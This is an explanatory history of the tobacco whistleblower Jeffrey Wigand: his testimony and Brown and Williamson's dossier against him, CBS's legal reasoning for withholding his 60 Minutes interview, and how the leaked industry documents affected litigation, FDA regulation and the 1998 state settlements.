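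Wigand therefore had to disobey one of two state courts. On 29 November about fifteen tobacco lawyers waited for him at the courthouse in Pascagoula, betting that he would not come. His lawyer, Ephraim Margolin, reportedly warned him that when he got home he "could very well go to jail". Wigand took some time to decide, arrived very late, and testified. Justice Department lawyers also questioned him in private for several hours, according to the Roanoke Times' *Tobacco Informant Questioned* (1995).

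Brown and Williamson immediately asked for Wigand to be held in contempt of the Kentucky order. In early December the Kentucky Supreme Court suspended the order and agreed to hear his appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995). But Wigand could not have known that when he testified. His position was worse than Victor DeNoble's had been in 1994, because Philip Morris had released DeNoble from his agreement before he spoke.

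The Mississippi judge, William Myers, sealed the deposition, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995). About eight weeks later, on 26 January 1996, the *Wall Street Journal* published extracts from a leaked copy, in which Wigand repeated his charges about the minutes and coumarin and accused Sandefur of lying to Congress. His reason, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*, was that several officers, "particularly Mr. Sandefur", had said that "we're in the nicotine delivery business".

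Wigand was the kind of witness a perjury case needed, but this remark was weaker evidence than it sounded. Sandefur had sworn that he believed nicotine was not addictive, and a man can think he is selling nicotine without thinking it is addictive, just as a coffee company might say it sells caffeine. The company's lawyers denied that Sandefur had lied and pointed out that nobody had yet cross-examined Wigand.

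### The 500-page dossier

In late November 1995, one of the company's lawyers recommended hiring Terry Lenzner, who ran a detective agency, and John Scanlon, a New York publicist. Lenzner's investigators visited Wigand's first wife and tried to find their 22-year-old daughter. Time magazine reported that two of the investigators went to the home of an old colleague, Carl Alfarano, wanting help with a "personality sketch". Company lawyers also subpoenaed Wigand's personnel file from the Louisville school system. By then he was teaching chemistry and Japanese at a high school for $30,000 a year.

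The result was a 500-page dossier, *The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record*, with sections on his crimes, his lies and his mental health. Some entries were absurd, such as returning a damaged knife to the manufacturer or making an allegedly false claim for $95.20 in dry cleaning. Others were serious, including shoplifting, violence against his wife and lying under oath.

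Scanlon had been passing the allegations to journalists for weeks. He told Brenner that it was not a smear campaign, because anyone would do the same with a witness who was not credible. Lawyers do routinely challenge a witness's honesty, but usually in court, where the witness can reply and a judge can rule out gossip. While waiting for an interview at the company's headquarters, Brenner overheard somebody in a lawyer's office say, "This will be blazed in the streets and the back alleys." A company spokesman, Joe Helewicz, said she had taken the conversation out of context.

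After the deposition leaked, the company's side gave the whole dossier to the *Wall Street Journal*, apparently without checking it. The newspaper investigated the main charges, with help from detectives working for Wigand's lawyer, Richard Scruggs. On 1 February it reported that many of the serious charges rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence". The claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting was "demonstrably untrue". Smith insisted that the dossier had no material inaccuracies and said the newspaper had ignored scores of lies the company had pointed out.

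The *Journal* had not cleared Wigand of everything. He admitted leaving a shop with a bottle of liquor in his pocket, but said he had forgotten his cash and was going to get it from the car, and that the court had dismissed the case. His wife, Lucretia, said that during a fight he had torn the telephone cord out of the wall and hit her in the nose. Wigand said she had hit him with a coat hanger and that he had called the police. If her account is true, what he did was much worse than the dossier's claims about knives and dry cleaning, but it has no bearing on whether Brown and Williamson bred Y-1 or put coumarin in pipe tobacco.

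The dossier also led federal prosecutors to investigate the company and Scanlon for possible witness intimidation. In May 1996 Mississippi asked a court to make Scanlon testify, alleging that he had leaked parts of the sealed deposition himself, according to PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition From New York PR*. Don Hewitt, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, told Brenner that he had received two of Wigand's depositions from Scanlon and believed one was under seal.

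### The statement that he knew of no fraud

The strongest item in the dossier was Wigand's own sworn testimony. Before he went public, a Justice Department lawyer had asked him whether cigarettes could be made less likely to start fires. He said they could not and that, as far as he knew, Brown and Williamson had never committed fraud.

He had a good explanation for the first answer. He said he changed his mind after CBS hired him to read Philip Morris papers, which showed that the rival company had worked on such a cigarette in the 1980s. Brown and Williamson emphasized the $12,000 CBS paid him for this, and Helewicz called him "a paid mercenary". But the documents were from Philip Morris, and at that time he refused to talk about Brown and Williamson.

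His answer about fraud is harder to excuse, because he already knew about the Vancouver minutes and the coumarin, and later described both as deception. A scientist might honestly hesitate to use a legal term like "fraud", and Wigand said he had not learned of BAT's early nicotine research until after he left. He also said that his severance agreement had bound him and that he had followed the company's legal advice to keep to its official line. If so, he gave a misleading answer under oath because the company had power over him. A jury could fairly be cautious about his word as a result. The same pressure is a reason to distrust reassuring testimony from anyone whose former employer can stop paying for a child's medical care.

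### Threats, divorce and the end of the lawsuit

In April 1994, soon after he began talking to government investigators, Wigand received two anonymous phone calls. He later read his diary entries about them to CBS. In the second call, on 28 April, a man told him to leave tobacco alone "or else you'll find your kids hurt". Wigand began carrying a handgun, and by January 1996 he also had bodyguards. That month someone left a bullet and another threat in the family's mailbox.

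Nobody ever showed who was responsible, and there is no evidence that the company was. After Wigand lost his temper with an FBI agent, the agent obtained a search warrant, took Wigand's computer and told lawyers that Wigand himself was a suspect. Brenner found no evidence for this.

By Wigand's account, the day after the bullet arrived, his wife told him he had put the family in danger and asked him to leave. He moved into a hotel under a false name, and she soon filed for divorce. According to 60 Minutes, she cited spousal abuse, although Brenner reports that both said their violent quarrel played no part in the divorce. They agreed that Brown and Williamson had put an unbearable strain on the marriage. There were other strains too. Their daughter's illness predated the trouble with the company, each had accused the other of drinking heavily, and Wigand had hidden from his wife that he meant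 to give the interview.

The company dropped its suit against Wigand as a condition of the national settlement that the industry and the state attorneys general announced on 20 June 1997, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand*. This spared him possible financial ruin, but it also meant that no court finally decided whether a company can use a confidentiality agreement to stop a scientist from talking about dangers to its customers.

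### The witness and the documents

Anti-smoking campaigners told Time in 1996 that they could manage even if Wigand vanished, because thirty years of internal documents were more damning than any single witness. They were probably right about addiction and cancer, on which he added little to what the company's lawyers and scientists had written. He was more useful in interpreting the documents, knowing, for example, that "increased biological activity" in a BAT report was a euphemism for cancer and other diseases.

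The documents made Wigand more believable, but they did not always confirm his account independently. After leaving the company, he had read thousands of pages of Williams's papers, and he told Brenner that they changed how he understood things he had seen there. Some of his later testimony may have agreed with the papers partly because he had read them. The Brazilian patent is better corroboration, because the FDA found it by following his suggestion. The Vancouver minutes are also better corroboration, because they came from another company's files. They confirmed most of his story and corrected some of the details. No such evidence supports his account of his private conversations with Sandefur.

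In Montreal in 2012, the smokers' lawyers used Wigand to put documents into evidence. The court would accept a document only if someone who had written or received it could confirm that it was genuine. Patrick Dunn, Imperial Tobacco's senior scientist, had received many of the documents the lawyers wanted to use, but he had died. Wigand had often been on the same circulation lists, so he could confirm documents in Dunn's place.

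## Why CBS withheld the Wigand interview

CBS recorded its interview with Jeffrey Wigand in August 1995, nearly four months before he testified in Pascagoula, but did not broadcast it until February 1996. CBS's lawyers stopped the story, although Brown and Williamson had not sued the network or, as far as the story's producer knew, even contacted it.

### From the interview to the broadcast

The producer was Lowell Bergman of *60 Minutes*, CBS's investigative programme. On 3 August the correspondent Mike Wallace interviewed Wigand on camera. Wigand was nervous about being sued, so Bergman gave him a handwritten note. In it, according to Brenner, Bergman promised that CBS would not run the interview without Wigand's permission and would reconsider the matter on 3 September. Two days before the interview, CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, had announced that Westinghouse would buy the network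 for $5.4 billion.

According to Frontline's *anatomy of a decision*, CBS's lawyers called Bergman to headquarters on 6 September, for the first time in his twelve years at the programme, and passed on an order from the general counsel, Ellen Kaden, to stop reporting the story. On 12 September Kaden explained her reasons to Bergman, Wallace, Don Hewitt, who ran *60 Minutes*, and Eric Ober, the president of CBS News. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, she said, so Brown and Williamson might sue CBS for tortious interference, the civil wrong of improperly causing someone to break a contract with a third party.

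Bergman had to cancel a trip to London to interview BAT executives. Three days after the meeting, a CBS lawyer called him during dinner at the Wigands' house and told him to leave at once.

Kaden asked an outside lawyer, P. Cameron DeVore, for a second opinion. DeVore generally agreed that a lawsuit was a serious possibility, and Kaden finalized her decision on 2 October. In Frontline's *a talk with lowell bergman*, Bergman recalls telephoning Ober the next morning to ask where the company stood. Ober replied that "the corporation would not risk its assets on this story."

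On 12 November *60 Minutes* broadcast an altered version that omitted the interview and Wigand's name and described how the industry intimidated whistleblowers and the press. Wallace told viewers that CBS's management had forbidden the programme to show an interview with a tobacco insider. Five days later the New York *Daily News*, which had obtained a draft script, named Wigand and printed his main allegations. CBS still withheld the interview until 26 January 1996, when it showed parts on the evening news. The *Wall Street Journal* published Wigand's deposition the same day, and *60 Minutes* broadcast the full story on 4 February.

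### What tortious interference means

News organisations were used to libel suits like Philip Morris's against ABC, which they could defeat by proving the story was true. A tortious interference claim concerns how journalists got their information, so proving the story was true does not automatically end the case. Few media lawyers had thought much about such claims, and LDRC's *LibelLetter* (1995), a newsletter for lawyers who defend the press, asked readers to send in any relevant court decisions they knew of.

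Goodale (1995), who had represented the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case, found no reported case in which anyone had sued a news organisation on this claim alone over something it had published. In *‘60 Minutes’ v. CBS and Vice Versa*, he noted that companies had added the claim to libel suits, but that judges had almost always dismissed it as an "end run" around press protections. One of those rulings came in an earlier case between Brown and Williamson and CBS. It would have helped CBS less in 1995, because a company suing over Wigand's breach of contract would not need to say that he had lied.

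Under New York's version of the law, the company would have to prove that CBS intentionally and improperly caused Wigand to break his agreement. CBS knew about the agreement and wanted him to talk, so the case would depend mainly on whether it had acted improperly. Courts decide this by weighing seven factors, which Goodale applied to a hypothetical case closely based on CBS's.

| What the court weighs | Goodale's view of CBS's position |
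|---|---|
| CBS's conduct | Paying Wigand for an earlier story was "a slight minus, at worst" |
| CBS's motive | It wanted to inform the public, not to damage the contract |
| The company's interest | Weak, if the information was true, important to the public and not a trade secret |
| CBS's interest | It believed the company's practices were harming people |
| Society's interest | The public's need for the information outweighed what CBS had done for Wigand |
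| How directly CBS caused the breach | Wigand was apparently eager to talk and might have done so anyway |
| The relationship between the parties | CBS was not a competitor trying to take the company's business |

Goodale thought CBS would win easily. He was probably right that it would win, but two of his assumptions were too favorable to CBS. He assumed that Wigand had revealed no trade secrets, though Brown and Williamson later accused Wigand of disclosing proprietary information. Wigand was also less eager to talk than Goodale supposed. Bergman said he had spent a year and a half trying to convince Wigand to tell his story in public, a statement that would have helped a lawyer trying to prove inducement.

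### The damages and the Texaco case

A company that wins such a case can recover its losses from the breach. Goodale thought that the interview alone would have cost Brown and Williamson almost nothing, and that the "real money" would be in a claim over the broadcast to millions of viewers. Bergman remembered being told that if Wigand had made everything up, there would have been no interference, because he would have revealed no secrets. "So the truer the story the greater the damages," he concluded. He described the danger fairly, but left out that the truth and importance of the story would also have been CBS's best defence.

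Brown and Williamson would still have had to show that the broadcast caused its losses, a requirement known as proximate causation. *Damage Considerations When the Press Is Sued for Gathering the News* (Foley and Schulz, 1997) lists it among the limits on damages. By August 1995 thousands of pages of the company's own documents were on the web, so it would have been hard to work out how much of any loss came from Wigand and how much from the documents.

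CBS executives had reason to fear a jury award as large as the one against Texaco in the 1980s. Pennzoil had agreed to buy a large share of Getty Oil, but Texaco then made a higher offer and bought the whole company. Pennzoil sued Texaco for tortious interference, and a Texas jury awarded it $10.5 billion. Most of this was the estimated cost of finding as much oil elsewhere, and $3 billion was punitive damages. The judgment drove Texaco into bankruptcy for a time. Tisch knew the case well because he had been a director of Getty and had testified at the trial. An award of that size would have been almost twice what Westinghouse was paying for CBS.

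But the cases had little in common. Texaco had taken a valuable asset from a rival bidder, and a jury could put a price on the oil, whereas CBS would have taken nothing from Brown and Williamson that it could use or sell.

At the National Press Club on 17 October, Hewitt said CBS had a solid story but might have to face jurors who were all related to tobacco workers. He called that "a $15 billion gun pointed at your head."

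### The fee, the indemnity and the promise

CBS's arrangements with Wigand also weakened its position. On 16 November the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the network had promised to protect him financially if the company sued him for libel, and not to air the interview without his approval. It also reported that he had earned $12,000 by reading Philip Morris's papers for an earlier programme. Wallace had mentioned none of this to viewers four days before. Lawyers interviewed in *Fighting Back* (Shepard, 1996) said that CBS would be vulnerable only if it had given Wigand something of value to break his agreement, and some thought these arrangements might qualify.

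CBS paid Wigand the fee for work on a different company, so it seems to have been the least of the network's problems, though a jury might still have suspected that CBS meant to win him over with it.

The promise to cover Wigand's legal costs was more serious, depending on how far it went. A promise limited to libel protects a source who tells the truth from being ruined by a lawsuit, but a promise to pay whatever he owed for breaking his confidentiality agreement would be much closer to paying him to break it. Wigand's lawyer asked for this broader protection and CBS at first refused, according to the media lawyer interviewed in Frontline's *victor kovner*. Kovner thought granting it might well have been tortious interference, and that the First Amendment might not have protected CBS. He saw no such danger in asking a source to talk.

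Such promises were also unusual. Lawyers for the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* told Shepard that their papers had never made one, although Wallace called them standard practice. ABC said it had agreed to pay a source's court costs in rare cases.

Kovner thought the promise to wait for Wigand's consent was the real reason CBS could not show the interview in November, and that the network should have said so. Bergman regarded his note about consent as a courtesy that did not give Wigand a veto. Even if Kovner was right about the note, it gave CBS no reason to stop investigating, and he called the order to stop "an extreme overreaction".

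Kaden's rule was also hard to apply consistently. According to Bergman, Kaden said it was fine to use confidential information from FBI or CIA agents, who are also sworn to secrecy. He took this to mean that only large companies' secrets were off limits.

### Was CBS really afraid of a lawsuit?

Kaden had good reasons to worry even if she expected CBS to win in the end. The network had once paid Brown and Williamson $3 million for libel, and ABC had just apologised to Philip Morris and paid its legal fees. She knew that Philip Morris had sent ABC a million pages of documents on red paper, which could not be photocopied, and that a Virginia judge had not considered this an abuse. CBS might have spent years in court over a claim that Goodale thought it could easily defeat. Kaden had also taken advice from DeVore, whom Kovner considered one of the best media lawyers in the country, although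 she would not show Wallace his memos.

Many journalists suspected that Kaden was really protecting CBS's sale to Westinghouse. A document that CBS filed on 18 October showed that Tisch would make about $12 million from the deal, Ober $1.46 million and Kaden $1.2 million. Brenner later put the gains of Ober and Kaden at $4 million or more each. A CBS spokesman, Tom Goodman, said the decision had nothing to do with the merger. Bergman had described the executives' financial interests in the introduction to his story, but Hewitt, Wallace and Ober agreed to remove this before the November broadcast.

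The timing is suggestive, and Glantz (2025), in *This is not the first time a sale of CBS caused problems*, still presumes that both ABC and CBS were protecting pending sales. Bergman, who had more reason than anyone to believe this, admitted that there was no hard evidence for it. Kovner thought Kaden's advice was honest. CBS's shareholders approved the sale on 17 November, but the network waited another eleven weeks to show the interview, which suggests that the vote was not the only obstacle. The legal risk and the sale are connected, because a company that is about to be sold has more to lose from a huge lawsuit, even a weak one. The sale most likely made CBS unwilling to take a risk that it might otherwise have accepted.

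The Tisch family also had an interest in tobacco. Through the Loews Corporation, Laurence Tisch and his brother controlled Lorillard, which earned about $700 million a year. Laurence's son Andrew was Lorillard's chairman and one of the seven executives the Justice Department was investigating for perjury. Wigand was going to be a witness. At the September meeting, someone asked how CBS could show "a piece that might put the chairman's son in jail". This was an exaggeration, because Wigand's evidence was about Thomas Sandefur and Brown and Williamson, not Andrew Tisch.

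Lorillard was also doing business with Brown and Williamson. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered Brown and Williamson to sell six discount brands, and by mid-October Liggett believed it had made the highest bid. Brown and Williamson sold the brands to Lorillard instead and announced the deal in late November. Its lawyer said Lorillard had made the better offer. The chairman's family was buying cigarette brands from the company his network had been investigating, though nobody has shown that the sale was connected to the interview.

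Laurence Tisch denied any part in the decision. "I read about it in the paper, the same way you did," he told Brenner. He also said he knew nothing about the brands and had nothing to do with Lorillard. When Wallace asked, Kaden said she had not told Tisch about the interview. Wallace found it strange that a general counsel would not tell her chairman about a risk she considered so grave. According to Kovner, Tisch had chosen to stay out of anything related to tobacco because of his family's investments. The Los Angeles Times (1995) called the theories about Lorillard and the merger "sheer speculation", though legitimate. There is still little evidence of Tisch's involvement beyond a motive.

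Another possible reason is that the story was not good enough. In Frontline's *lawrence grossman*, the former head of NBC News said there had been some concern about how strong it was. The story was also unfinished. Bergman told Shepard that he needed another month or two to check Wigand's claims and look for other witnesses and documents. That would have been a good reason to delay the broadcast, but CBS told him to stop checking. Hewitt had also shouted "Pulitzer Prize" when he saw a rough cut in September, but in November he told the *New York Times* that the version without Wigand was probably better.

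Grossman put most of the blame on the people who ran the news division. He said that managers are responsible for deciding whether to take the risks that lawyers point out. Hewitt and Wallace were famous and rich, and could have threatened to make the dispute public. Wallace made clear early on that he would not resign over the story, and he and Hewitt told the *New York Times* that they had no objection to the decision. A few days later Wallace said on television that "we were caving in". In 1997 he called CBS's refusal "inexcusable" in PBS's *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*.

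### What the deposition changed

By late November Wigand's name and his main allegations were public. Ober promised that CBS would now fully indemnify him against Brown and Williamson's lawsuit, though the network had not aired his interview. The *Daily News* had taken its story from CBS's script, so if Brown and Williamson had sued CBS then, the company could have argued that its secrets came out because *60 Minutes* had persuaded Wigand to talk.

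The deposition gave CBS a separate source for many of the same charges. Mississippi had subpoenaed Wigand, and he had answered under oath in a lawsuit, so nobody could say that CBS had induced him to testify. The risk of prosecution for perjury also made him a somewhat more credible source. The judge had sealed the transcript, so CBS could not get a copy from the court, but the *Wall Street Journal* took the risk of publishing it. After that, Brown and Williamson would have struggled to show that a broadcast repeating the charges had done it much further harm.

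The *Journal* had already published much of what was in the story CBS was holding back. On 18 October, about two weeks after Kaden's final decision, it reported how cigarette companies used ammonia to increase the effect of nicotine. Wigand had guided its reporters, but they relied on two internal Brown and Williamson reports and did not name him. The article won a Pulitzer Prize.

CBS had other reasons to change its mind. John Scanlon, Brown and Williamson's publicist, had told Wallace in January that the company would not sue, and Wallace warned Hewitt that NBC was about to put Wigand on the air. When Wallace introduced the interview on 4 February, he said that a lawsuit was still possible.

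Brown and Williamson, which had already sued Wigand, subpoenaed CBS for the unbroadcast parts of the interview and for testimony from eight CBS employees. A New York court cancelled the subpoenas later that month, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court quashes “60 Minutes” subpoenas in tobacco case* (1996). The court held that the company had not shown that it needed the material, and that it could get anything CBS had left out from Wigand himself.

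## What the disclosures changed in law and politics

When CBS finally broadcast the Wigand interview in February 1996, the tobacco companies were in more legal trouble than ever. Time counted five states suing them and five grand juries investigating possible perjury and other misconduct. The FDA had also proposed to regulate cigarettes.

Many people credit the leaks for all of this. The five states sued months before a jury ruled against a cigarette company in 1996, and an earlier jury had awarded damages to Rose Cipollone's husband in 1988. Cummings, Brown and Steger get this order wrong in *Documents*, an encyclopedia entry, where they write that the disclosures resulted in the first jury verdict against a cigarette company, in 1996, and that dozens of other lawsuits followed, including the states'.

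Judging what the leaks caused means asking whether each outcome was under way before Merrell Williams's papers came out in May 1994, whether anyone used the papers to bring it about, and whether legal discovery would have produced the same evidence anyway.

| Outcome | Under way before the leak? | Part played by Williams's papers | Would discovery have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi's suit, May 1994 | Yes, since 1993 | Small | The case needed little inside evidence |
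| The FDA's proposed rule, August 1995 | Yes, since February 1994 | Evidence of intent | Not in time |
| The Carter verdict, August 1996 | No | Large | Not in time |
| Liggett's settlements, 1996 and 1997 | No | Indirect | Probably, since Liggett mainly feared the lawsuits |
| The state settlements, 1998 | Partly | Small beside the Minnesota documents | Yes |
| The racketeering judgment, 2006 | No | Small | Mostly |

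### Mississippi's lawsuit

In 1993 a Mississippi lawyer suggested to Mike Moore, the attorney general, that the state sue the tobacco companies for what it spent on sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans. Richard Scruggs was working on the case by the end of that year, according to a 1998 article in The New York Review of Books about *Cornered*, Peter Pringle's history of the tobacco lawsuits. Pringle dates the new wave of litigation from 1993, according to a Boston University review of the book.

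Moore's legal theory was "unjust enrichment", meaning that the companies had kept the profits from cigarettes while taxpayers paid for the illnesses. Because the plaintiff was a state, the companies could not argue that it had chosen to smoke. The states would have had to prove both that a company had sold the cigarettes and that smoking caused the illnesses, although an industry lawyer complained to Time that they thought they had to prove only the sale. They could prove that smoking caused the illnesses with published research, so they did not need a memo by Brown and Williamson's lawyer.

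Williams's papers seem to have made Scruggs more confident of winning, and they were useful evidence of deceit. The suit also produced new disclosures, because Mississippi's subpoena allowed Wigand to testify about Brown and Williamson under oath. CBS later relied on that testimony.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also had more money than before. Wendell Gauthier, a New Orleans lawyer, persuaded sixty others to put in $100,000 a year each for a class action on behalf of addicted smokers. The total of $6 million a year was far more than any single smoker's lawyer could afford, though the industry was spending about $600 million a year on lawyers. Gauthier's case grew out of the accusations about nicotine that Kessler and ABC made in February 1994, before Williams's papers came out. A federal appeals court threw the case out in May 1996.

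Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) say in *Decades of Deceit* that the revelations of 1994 "ignited" the new lawsuits. This may well be true of their own case, since they represented Minnesota, which sued that August, three months after the leak, but it is not true of Mississippi's. Richard Daynard pointed out to *Time* that later states had another reason to sue, because once one state had won hundreds of millions of dollars for its taxpayers, no attorney general would want to explain why he had not tried.

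### The FDA's proposed rule

More than two months before the leak, Kessler had announced that the FDA was reconsidering its position on cigarettes, but he lacked evidence that the companies intended nicotine to act as a drug. The Brown and Williamson papers supplied some, as did Victor DeNoble's testimony and the high-nicotine tobacco that Wigand had helped the agency find.

In August 1995 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to treat cigarettes as a combination of a drug and a device for delivering it. It wanted to stop companies from selling cigarettes through vending machines or by mail, giving away free samples, or advertising outdoors within 1,000 feet of a school, but it did not propose to ban cigarettes.

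The FDA could not have waited for smokers' lawyers to obtain the same papers, because Minnesota did not get the most sensitive company documents until 1998. Without the leaked papers, the agency might still have built a case from patents and former employees, but with much less direct evidence of what senior managers thought they were selling.

The proposal also needed President Clinton's support. According to Cummings and colleagues, Clinton said in 1996 that the disclosures had affected his decision. The New York Review of Books reports that his political adviser, Dick Morris, was urging him in 1995 to attack the tobacco companies because it would be popular. Both accounts could be true, and attacking the companies may have been popular partly because of the disclosures.

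In March 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rule by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress had never meant the agency to regulate tobacco, so evidence of the manufacturers' intent was not enough to uphold the rule. Congress gave the FDA that power in 2009.

### Grady Carter's $750,000

The Carter verdict is the best example of an outcome that depended on the leak. Grady Carter, a retired air traffic controller, had smoked for about 44 years, mostly Lucky Strikes, when doctors found he had lung cancer in 1991. According to Frontline's *Grady Carter*, he was appalled in 1994 to see the seven executives tell Congress that tobacco was not addictive. He sued Brown and Williamson in 1995 through Woody Wilner, a lawyer in Jacksonville, Florida.

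Judge Brian Davis let Wilner show the jury 21 of the leaked documents. In August 1996, after a three-week trial, the jurors awarded Carter $750,000. They found that cigarettes were defective and that the company had been negligent, according to CancerNetwork's *Jury Decision Rattles Tobacco Company Stock Prices*. This was the second award of damages against a tobacco company in forty years, CBS News' *Florida Court Rules For Ex-Smoker* explains, but an appeal court had overturned the first, in the Cipollone case. Frontline nevertheless calls Carter's win the first by an individual smoker in a suit against a tobacco company.

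Wilner could not have got these papers through discovery in time, since Brown and Williamson had handed over very few documents in earlier cases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Denies B&W's Bid for Verdict Reversal*, the company asked Judge Davis to reverse the verdict, arguing that its internal documents had unfairly prejudiced the jury, and he refused.

American Tobacco owned Lucky Strikes when Carter smoked them, and Brown and Williamson was in court only because it had since taken over that company. Its lawyer, Tom Bezanson, told the Florida Supreme Court in 1999 that Carter had never accused Brown and Williamson itself of anything, yet evidence of its conduct had come up at the trial "over and over again", according to a rough transcript from WFSU, a Florida public broadcaster. Bezanson had a point, because a 1963 memo by Brown and Williamson's lawyer is not evidence of what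 American Tobacco knew. Earlier in the hearing, Wilner had said that he neither pleaded nor argued a claim about Brown and Williamson's own conduct, and that the judge had not asked the jury to decide one. But jurors who had read 21 documents like that memo may have been angry with the company anyway.

In 1998 an appeal court threw out the award because Carter had sued more than four years after he "knew or should have known" that smoking had made him ill, according to the Media Awareness Project's *Florida Court Reverses 1996 Tobacco Verdict*, a reposted news report. The dispute was about a few days in February 1991. Carter's doctors first mentioned cancer as a possibility, along with tuberculosis and pneumonia, and a biopsy confirmed it about a week later. The Florida Supreme Court took the case because the ruling conflicted with an earlier decision, Harding writes in the court's opinion,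 *Grady Carter, et al., Petitioners*. In November 2000 it restored the award. This was the first time a state's highest court had upheld damages against a tobacco company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida Court Upholds Smoker’s Award*.

The verdict mattered mainly because it frightened investors, who evidently thought other smokers would soon win too. Philip Morris was not a defendant, but the next day its shares lost about 14 per cent of their value, or $12 billion.

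They were partly wrong. In 1997 a jury found for R.J. Reynolds against the family of a smoker who had died of cancer. David Adelman, a stock market analyst, said the verdict showed that "the world hasn't changed", according to the Media Awareness Project's *People believe in personal choice*. The smoker had said on videotape that she knew smoking was hazardous, and she had not tried to stop until three weeks before she learned she had cancer. Jurors could still decide that a smoker had made a free choice. Williams's papers were also less useful in this case because they came from a different company.

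### Liggett changes sides

Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette companies, was the first to settle. In March 1996 its owner, Bennett LeBow, agreed to pay five states and Gauthier's group of lawyers, accept limits on advertising, and stop opposing FDA regulation. A year later Liggett settled with more states in a deal in which it admitted that smoking is addictive and causes disease, and gave up its claims of attorney-client privilege.

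LeBow, a corporate raider, was mainly trying to protect his investment. Liggett had spent an estimated $75 million on the Cipollone case alone, and one large defeat could have ruined it. Its shares rose 18 per cent the day after the first deal. He was also trying to win control of R.J. Reynolds's parent company, RJR Nabisco, whose shareholders would have welcomed a way out of the lawsuits.

Williams's papers did not come from Liggett's files, and no jury had yet seen them when LeBow made the first deal. They may have made him more pessimistic about future trials, but facing lawsuits from several states at once is enough to explain his decision. The leak probably influenced the second deal more, because by then the Carter case had shown that such papers could sway a jury.

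LeBow's decision to give up privilege made Liggett a kind of informant, and the other companies tried to stop it from handing over about 2,400 documents. They argued that their lawyers had worked on a joint defence, so one company could not give up the privilege for all of them. This dispute became part of a much larger one in Minnesota.

### Thirty-five million pages

Williams's 4,000 pages were a tiny fraction of what the companies eventually released, but about three times as many as Brown and Williamson had produced in all its earlier lawsuits. Ciresi and colleagues give figures for several companies, and *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) gives the total for the 1980s.

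| | Pages produced earlier | Pages produced in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| BAT | None | Several million |
| The whole industry | About 1.7 million in 1980s cases | About 35 million |

The leak could have hindered discovery. Walburn recalls that in 1994 many lawyers thought they already had all the documents they needed. The companies offered Minnesota only what they had produced in other cases. Walburn and her colleagues refused the offer because they thought Williams's papers were "only the tip of the iceberg".

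The companies resisted disclosure for years. Their lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive". The companies also refused to hand over the indexes they had made of their files, including one on which R.J. Reynolds had spent $90 million. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick calculated that without the indexes, five lawyers working twelve hours a day would need nine years to read nine million pages. Minnesota needed sixteen months and eight court orders to get the indexes.

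The hardest fight was over privilege. The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents, often with descriptions too vague to show whether the claim of privilege was justified. R.J. Reynolds described more than 6,800 of them with phrases such as "scientific research". Fitzpatrick eventually ordered the release of about 39,000, some because they were scientific papers rather than legal advice and others because they fell under the crime-fraud exception. The companies handed them over on 7 April 1998, when the trial was nearly finished.

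Most of the 35 million pages were useless. Walburn mentions thousands about tobacco beetles. Her team copied only 1 or 2 per cent, but shared this selection with every other state that was suing. It included evidence against companies that Williams's papers could not reach:

- In 1958 three British scientists visited American tobacco companies and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer.
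- In 1969 William Dunn of Philip Morris asked whether the company really wanted to "tout cigarette smoke as a drug". "It is, of course," he added, but he saw "dangerous FDA implications" if outsiders heard the company talking that way.
- In 1973 R.J. Reynolds took apart its rival's Marlboro cigarettes to find out why they sold so well. It concluded that Philip Morris had made the smoke less acidic, which increased the proportion of free nicotine, and set out to do the same.
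- Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, wrote a note about shipping documents to Cologne, where the company had a laboratory. He wrote that if anyone had to send important letters to his home, he would "act on them and destroy". When Minnesota's lawyers questioned him, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

Discovery eventually produced the Yeaman memo, the most famous of Williams's papers. Ciresi and colleagues cite it by the reference number of Brown and Williamson's copy in the Minnesota case. But the memo had been on the internet since 1995, so the company had nothing to gain by hiding it. If Williams had never taken it, the company would probably have claimed privilege, and Minnesota might have had to wait until April 1998. The leak therefore gave the industry's opponents the memo up to four years earlier, and the FDA's proposal and the Carter trial both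 fell within those years.

It is less certain that discovery would have gone so far without the leak. Lawyers had sought the privileged papers for years. In 1992 Judge H. Lee Sarokin, hearing a New Jersey smoker's case, read some of them and found evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud. An appeals court set aside his ruling on procedural grounds and took him off the case. The following year the smoker's lawyers asked to withdraw because they could not afford to go on. Minnesota had the same legal argument, but also the resources of a state, a large health insurer and a law firm willing to spend four years on the case. Those resources probably mattered more than Williams's leak, but the leak had shown that there was something worth finding. Ciresi and colleagues note that as recently as 1992 the legal scholar Robert Rabin had thought new lawsuits unlikely to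 uncover "egregious evidence of a cover-up".

### The settlements of 1998

The companies settled with Minnesota on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. In November they settled with 46 other states, agreeing to make yearly payments and restrict their advertising. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already made separate deals.

The talks that led to these deals began before any jury had seen the leaked papers. By the summer of 1996, Scruggs was negotiating secretly with Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. The companies offered $150 billion in return for fifteen years of immunity from lawsuits and freedom from FDA regulation of nicotine. The Carter verdict sped up the talks. In June 1997 the two sides announced a deal worth $368.5 billion, but only Congress could grant the legal protection the companies wanted.

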